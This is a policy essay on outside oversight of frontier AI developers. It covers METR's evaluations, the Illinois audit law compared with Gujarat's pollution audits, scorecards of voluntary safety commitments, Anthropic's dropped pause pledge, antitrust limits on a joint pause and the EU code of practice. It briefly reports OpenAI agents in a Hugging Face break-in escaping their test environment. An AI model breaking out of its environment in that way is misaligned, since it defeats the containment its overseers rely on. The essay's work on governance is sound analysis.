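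Even a critical reviewer sees only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report.

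Evaluators disagree about who should pay for this work. Donations provide most of METR's funding. It takes no money from AI companies and now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes earlier wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". AI companies do give METR large amounts of free model use. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help.

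By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as auditors do in established industries. Apollo has a point about scale, since donors may not want to fund hundreds of auditors indefinitely. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes an evaluator who describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and unable to keep up with requests from companies and governments. But the Gujarat result suggests that the fee should reach the auditor through a third party.

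METR's refusal of money from AI companies solves the problem of payment, but a company can still turn METR away. Under the new rules in Gujarat, a plant could neither pay its auditor nor turn the auditor away.

If a developer refuses access, an evaluator can wait until the model is public and test it from outside. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models that METR ran without DeepSeek's involvement. Such tests can only measure what a released model can do. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has been able to evaluate a model without the provider's agreement since August 2026.

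Evaluators with deep access to a model also have to protect the developer's confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but makes it harder to notice if the evaluators are too lenient with the developer.

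### Goodwill and the burden of proof

Some critics argue that evaluators who need a company's goodwill can't be independent of it, and METR's own disclosures are the best evidence for this. METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this is partly why it offered a silent exit and was reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented beneath METR's report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

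People also move between evaluators and developers, which the critics consider as important as money. A researcher who criticises a company may be criticising former colleagues or a future employer.

METR stands by its conclusions and points to its disclosure of these pressures. Its record gives it some support. After the unfavourable review in May 2026, METR published in October an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended the relationship. It also investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. But outsiders see only the cases in which a company stayed. If a fifth company had joined the early 2026 pilot and left after reading METR's private findings, the published report would have named the same four participants.

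The critics also object to where the burden of proof falls. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI developer can usually release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and voluntary evaluators take on that job. Tests can find a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none, so this arrangement favours the developer whenever the tests are incomplete. A clean result may also reassure the public more than it should. Some critics conclude that the money spent on voluntary evaluations would do more good in campaigns for binding limits on what companies may build.

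The evaluators reply, in part, that their critics misunderstand what they are trying to do. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* denies that METR has ever meant to claim that it provides meaningful oversight. METR aimed to design tests that governments or other auditors could use. Lawmakers can hardly require an audit that nobody knows how to carry out, and the trial projects have produced methods and experienced people that a law could draw on.

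This is a good reason to run pilots. It is a weaker reason to keep relying on them once the methods exist.

METR's reviews of developers' risk reports also partly answer the complaint about proof. The developer has to argue that the risk is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. An inadequate argument counts against the company even if nobody has found a dangerous ability. The remaining weakness is that the reviews are not binding. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's case was inadequate, but it could not make Anthropic improve the case or delay a model.

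### Proposals to make audits compulsory

METR wants outside assessments to become regular practice across the industry. It recommends assessing whole companies at intervals instead of single models at release, because models used inside a company can pose risks before they are released. It also wants clearer standards for what a company must show the assessor and what the public may read. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from a Secure AI Now campaign newsletter, asks the US Congress to require such assessments.

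Stein and colleagues add two proposals that resemble parts of the Gujarat scheme. They suggest that a public body appoint an auditor from a pool according to expertise, and that public money and industry fees together fund the work. They would also guarantee access for researchers and public bodies, and link audit results to enforcement.

Illinois has the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first meet both conditions, whichever is later.

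The rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are as follows:

- The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.
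- The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking, demand confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.
- The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where needed. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, set out the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
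- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five more years.
- A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue.

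The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, report on new models, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but would not have to test the model. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The American chemical industry's audits of management systems had the same weakness.

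### The Illinois rules against the Gujarat evidence

On the choice and payment of auditors, the Illinois law is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the one that worked.

| | Gujarat's old rules | Rules in the experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | Central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, at a negotiated price that can't depend on the result |
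| Rechecks by someone else | No regular programme | 20% of readings, unannounced | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |
| Limit on repeat work | Three years in a row | Same auditor rules, with random assignment | None |
| Who receives the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Developer, which passes on a redacted copy |

The ban on payment by results is a safeguard, but it covers only the current contract, so a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year after an unfavourable report. Very few companies will meet the law's size threshold, so each one will be a valuable client. An auditor with three such clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one of them left.

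Developers will also have a strong reason to prefer a lenient auditor. A developer faces the same penalties for not complying with its own framework as for not getting an audit, so a report that describes serious deviations could help the attorney general bring a case against the company that paid for it.

The state will find it hard to notice a lenient report. The agency and the attorney general may ask to see it, but the developer can black out trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those are likely to include the passages an expert would most want to check. The Act does not require auditors to hold a licence that the state could revoke, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report. In Gujarat, auditors misreported even though the regulator could ban dishonest ones.

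Auditors may behave better in Illinois than in Gujarat, for several reasons. They must sign a report that is partly public, and the few organisations qualified to do the work have reputations to protect. The companies they audit will also face close attention from journalists and rival researchers, unlike small textile plants. The law forbids conflicts of interest that the old Gujarat system tolerated, such as payment that depends on the report's contents. Nobody can say before the first audits how much these differences will matter.

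Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. The Act already lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering it, so the legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge and have the state pay the auditors. The state could also choose the auditor. A random draw would be crude with only two or three qualified firms, but even a draw between two would prevent a developer from picking the more lenient one. Changing the individuals on the audit team from year to year would address the problem of familiarity that Short, Toffel and Hugill found in factory audits.

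Rechecks would be harder because a second team rerunning a random sample of tests would need the same confidential access as the first, which adds cost and another chance of a leak. An accuracy bonus would be harder still. In Gujarat, a laboratory could check an auditor's figure by measuring the waste water again, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, and no measurement could settle the question.

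The audits would also need to be backed by a credible threat of penalties to change how developers behave. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when auditors reported honestly to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the audit rule to apply.

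## Scoring AI companies against their voluntary promises

Even without access to a company's AI models, outsiders can check whether it has published the documents it promised. Researchers and campaign groups have scored AI companies in this way on the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, also grades companies on how safely they behave, whether or not they promised anything.

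### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy);
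4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish what their models can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. research the risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set no penalties, appointed nobody to check, and did not define what would count as keeping a promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore had to write their own criteria for the 16 companies:

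1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording.
2. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and news reports.
3. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A company earned the point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Both made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI scored zero on this indicator, although it had the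 highest total score of any company.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself may explain little of this gap, because the forum's members are leading developers with a lot to publish about their models. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models at all, so promises about protecting model weights barely applied to them.

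Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, because its tables credit Palantir with full marks while its text lists Palantir among the zeros. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%.)

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

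Some high scores are just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. Wang, Huang and colleagues also credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

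The scores are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so they shouldn't be used to rank the companies now. They also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have been red-teaming its models before it promised to. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

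### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, required each company to:

- set thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable;
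- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- say what it would do if a model crossed one.

Companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. They could change their approach later, as long as they explained the change publicly.

Of the 16 companies, three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies in August 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from ten of the 16 and from two companies that had joined later, Magic and Nvidia. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on personal devices.

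METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded what the frameworks contained and judged the companies much more harshly. It found that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list of published frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group also criticised all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague thresholds, a serious fault under the Seoul text, which specifies that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

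The number of frameworks then stopped growing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a detailed assessment from December 2025, covered twelve companies. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the same number as METR a year earlier. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework. Companies that were willing to publish seem to have responded to the deadline, but the two governments had no way to penalize those that were not.

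### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the source for the status of Mistral and Z.ai. It grades nine companies on a much wider range of conduct. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

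The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, test scores and journalism. They also sent each company a questionnaire, and five of the nine replied. Seven outside reviewers then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
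|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

xAI published a framework and still failed. The reviewers found that it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds had no practical effect.

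#### How OpenAI can score 83% and get a C

OpenAI's two results differ mainly because the White House scorecard measures disclosure and the index measures adequacy. For example, OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming on the scorecard because it had published evidence of internal tests, external tests and coverage of the listed risks. The index reviewers thought OpenAI tested more broadly than its rivals, but gave it only a C+ for risk assessment. They objected that OpenAI paid some of its outside testers and finished external testing only after its staff had been using the model widely. They also found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous.

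The index also covers matters on which companies had promised the White House little or nothing. The best grade for existential safety was a D+, which lowers every company's average. OpenAI did best in information sharing, the area closest to what the White House scorecard measured, where it got a B-.

The two scorecards rank the companies they share in largely the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both, followed by Google and then Meta. The White House commitments were modest enough that a company could show it had kept most of them and still be, in the reviewers' opinion, badly prepared for the most severe risks.

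#### The institute's own views

The institute did not tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator, so one reviewer might care most about external testing and another about experiments inside the company. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. Small differences in score, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are meaningless.

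The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. The institute replies in effect that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

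The institute's views also affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could have excellent safeguards and do badly on both. But these are only two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so they can't explain the low grades. The reviewers' general pessimism is a more likely source of bias, and it would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the ranking.

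Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. The objection has some force for indicators such as whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, which could have set out this argument.

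### The retreat from promises to pause

The most serious change the index records is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous. METR (2025) had found in March 2025 that company policies commonly included conditions for halting deployment.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest safety framework of this kind. It set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026,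 removed that language.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing such tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
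- **Governments had not followed.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **It couldn't meet the highest requirements alone.** The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

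Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Another argument they report is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

That incentive was becoming a practical problem just before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model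 pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

Anthropic accepted some scrutiny despite the change. It had already published the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that METR reviewed, because it no longer trusted its own judgment about the threshold. But the episode shows why a company is poorly placed to decide when its most demanding promise takes effect.

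#### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Stronger security against theft by states, for example, moved from the first group to the second. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not consider hard commitments.

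Most of this still relies on what Anthropic reports about itself. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. An April 2026 update slightly loosened that restriction by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request a review and approve the reviewer.

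The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did less. Since the rewrite, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

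Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a pause would have attracted far more public attention than a report admitting that the risk is too high. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise concludes that Anthropic is giving up on hard commitments, but credits it for doing so openly and for not doing it right before a model release.

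Openness is an advantage because it lets others plan around what Anthropic will actually do. It is also all that a voluntary policy can guarantee, since nobody outside the company could enforce either the old version or the new one.

#### The other companies

The evidence on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta comes from the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models. If it does so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other companies, and not increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework still provides for halting development at its highest level of danger, so OpenAI has weakened its pledge but not abandoned it. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier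 versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. OpenAI can't have done so, because its change came ten months earlier. Google DeepMind and Meta issued their current frameworks in April 2026, after Anthropic's, but the timing doesn't prove they copied it. All four companies faced the same competitive pressure. TikTok had attached a similar condition to its fact-checking promises under the EU's disinformation code.

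These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't control. That promise made no exception for what competitors do. The companies could answer that the same text lets them change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. The commitments gave neither government the authority to decide which reading is right.

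### Antitrust law and a joint pause

If companies won't pause because rivals would carry on, the obvious solution is for everyone to pause together. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having that option, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The index expresses scepticism about these statements. Each proposal would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and their proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

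A joint pause also raises a legal problem that a unilateral one does not. A company can generally delay its own product, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because customers usually end up with less choice or higher prices. The promise "we will stop if our model is too dangerous" therefore carried little antitrust risk. Companies replaced it with "we will stop if the others do", which sounds much more like an offer to a competitor to make such an agreement.

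On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the AI developer SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. They will have to show that the leaders reached an agreement rather than merely expressing similar opinions. But even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious about safety talks.

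The companies' leaders disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right about different activities. Companies can exchange testing methods, or warn each other about attempts to steal model weights, without limiting what anyone sells. But an agreement not to release models above a certain level of ability directly limits competition, whatever its purpose.

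The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that the antitrust experts who answered its question mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems sensible for routine cooperation, because it could list the kinds of information that companies may share without giving a few dominant firms a general licence to coordinate. But it would not stop customers from bringing their own lawsuits, and it would probably not be enough for a joint pause.

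A government could avoid most of the problem by ordering the pause itself. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind a company that refused to join. But it would not bind developers in other countries, so it would meet only part of the condition Anthropic and OpenAI set.

### What the scores change

Some evidence suggests that companies care about their grades. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, told Axios that the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, whereas interest was low at first. Tegmark has an obvious stake in believing this, and xAI, which had answered earlier questionnaires, did not answer this one.

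Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and running more tests. It may have made these changes to get a better grade, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching, and the institute connects the new frameworks with them. No one has compared graded companies with similar ungraded ones, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry, and there may be too few leading developers to do so.

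Scores may have more effect through the people who use them than on companies directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil-society groups, Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use in their campaigns. An AI scorecard could similarly help legislators by showing which promises companies don't keep when nothing compels them to.

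The promises have had a clearer effect than the scores. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. Williams and Freund add that these frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. Companies therefore did useful early work on writing rules, the first duty of oversight, though they later loosened some of their own.

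Scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. A company can raise its mark on a disclosure scorecard by publishing a web page about something it already does, and it may lose marks on an adequacy scorecard for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests fitted in with its internal use of a model, and reviewers criticised it for what it disclosed. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. If Anthropic restored the pledge without intending to keep it, its grade might improve while the public became worse informed.

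Neither scorecard covers the security of model weights well. Wang, Huang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish about it. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out of its indicators because companies rarely disclose anything about it, and instead looked at how companies assess their models' hacking abilities. The institute also acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

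The index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, using evidence up to early June 2026. The Hugging Face break-in came to light the next month. The grade could still be right, since OpenAI may well have tested more thoroughly than its rivals. But the reviewers graded documents and questionnaire answers, and could not inspect the test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from.

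## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes in detail how a provider can meet them. The AI Office, a public authority, can investigate providers that may not have met these duties. It can now demand information that providers have not released, whereas people who grade companies' voluntary promises can read only what the companies choose to release.

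### What signing changes

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

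Articles 53 and 55 don't go into much detail. Article 55, for example, doesn't say how many tests are enough or what result should stop a release. Article 56 therefore provides for voluntary codes of practice. The Act requires an official assessment of whether such a code covers the duties in both articles. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that this code is adequate.

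A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the European Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. But the Commission acknowledges in the code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, adds that signing gives no "presumption of conformity", which would mean that a provider is taken to comply unless someone shows otherwise. Under the Act, a provider can get this presumption only through a formal European standard.

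A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission also uses these guidelines to promise signatories more trust and to tell other companies to expect more requests for information, in greater detail. The main reward for signing is therefore an easier way to prove compliance.

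### Who wrote the code

The AI Office picked independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the code, rather than writing it itself. The selection criteria included having no financial interests in the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The 13 chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. They came from industry, universities and civil society, and commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025.

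Model providers had more access than other participants. Everyone could send written comments and attend large plenary meetings, but the AI Office also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs. It had good reason to do so, because providers would have to follow the code and knew best what was technically possible. But campaign groups had to compete with hundreds of others for attention and had no similar small meeting in which to argue about the wording of a measure. Two such groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that large technology companies had been given privileged access.

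### How fundamental rights left the core list

The most important list in the code names the systemic risks that every provider of a highly capable model must assess. It changed during the drafting:

- **First draft, November 2024.** The list had six entries: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.
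- **Third draft, March 2025.** Four were left: cyber offence, the chemical-to-nuclear group, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, moved to a separate list that companies could consider.
- **Final code, July 2025.** The same four remained compulsory. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and fundamental rights are among the areas they have to consider when they do so.

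Civil-society groups objected to the third draft, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that the Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on fundamental rights, and that drafters of a voluntary code had no authority to make part of that definition optional.

Companies, by contrast, complained that the code demanded more than the Act. When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope.

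The drafters relied on another part of the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs call this the core of the definition. On that reading, discrimination doesn't belong on a list for the most capable models, because a much weaker model can also reject job applicants unfairly.

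This is a reasonable interpretation, and it fits the argument that regulators should deal with biased hiring tools through rules on uses. It works less well for rights that a highly capable model could threaten in a new way. A government might use such a model to read every citizen's messages, which would take far too many officials to do by hand. Under the final code, the provider decides whether that is a systemic risk of its model.

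The European Commission hasn't fully adopted the narrower list. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks. A provider that ignored these threats because they aren't on the code's core list would be taking a legal risk.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the code had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. No Chinese developer had signed. The European Commission's page had listed 28 names in April, but eight small organisations later disappeared from it and one joined. The Commission gave no reason for the changes.

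Meta is the only large American developer of widely used general-purpose models that refused to sign any of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency and copyright chapters, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties in those areas. xAI said that parts of the other chapters would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach.

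xAI's signature makes a useful test of the code, because the chapter it signed requires the link between risk thresholds and release decisions that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found missing. If the reviewers were right, the AI Office could ask xAI to explain the gap without having to show that any of its models is dangerous.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A company starts by writing a safety framework, as many developers had already done voluntarily, but the code is more specific about what has to be in it. Among other things, the framework must include:

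- the points during training and use at which the company will run extra tests;
- the levels of risk it distinguishes, what it considers acceptable, and why;
- the safeguards it would need at each level;
- an estimate of when it expects a model to pass the highest level that any of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decision to go ahead with a model.

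Before release, the company must complete a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It analyses each one, for example with tests and expert judgment.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

The company then reports the results to the AI Office. It also has to run lighter tests throughout the model's life and monitor how people use it after release. An appendix also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches properly and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while so few evaluators are qualified.

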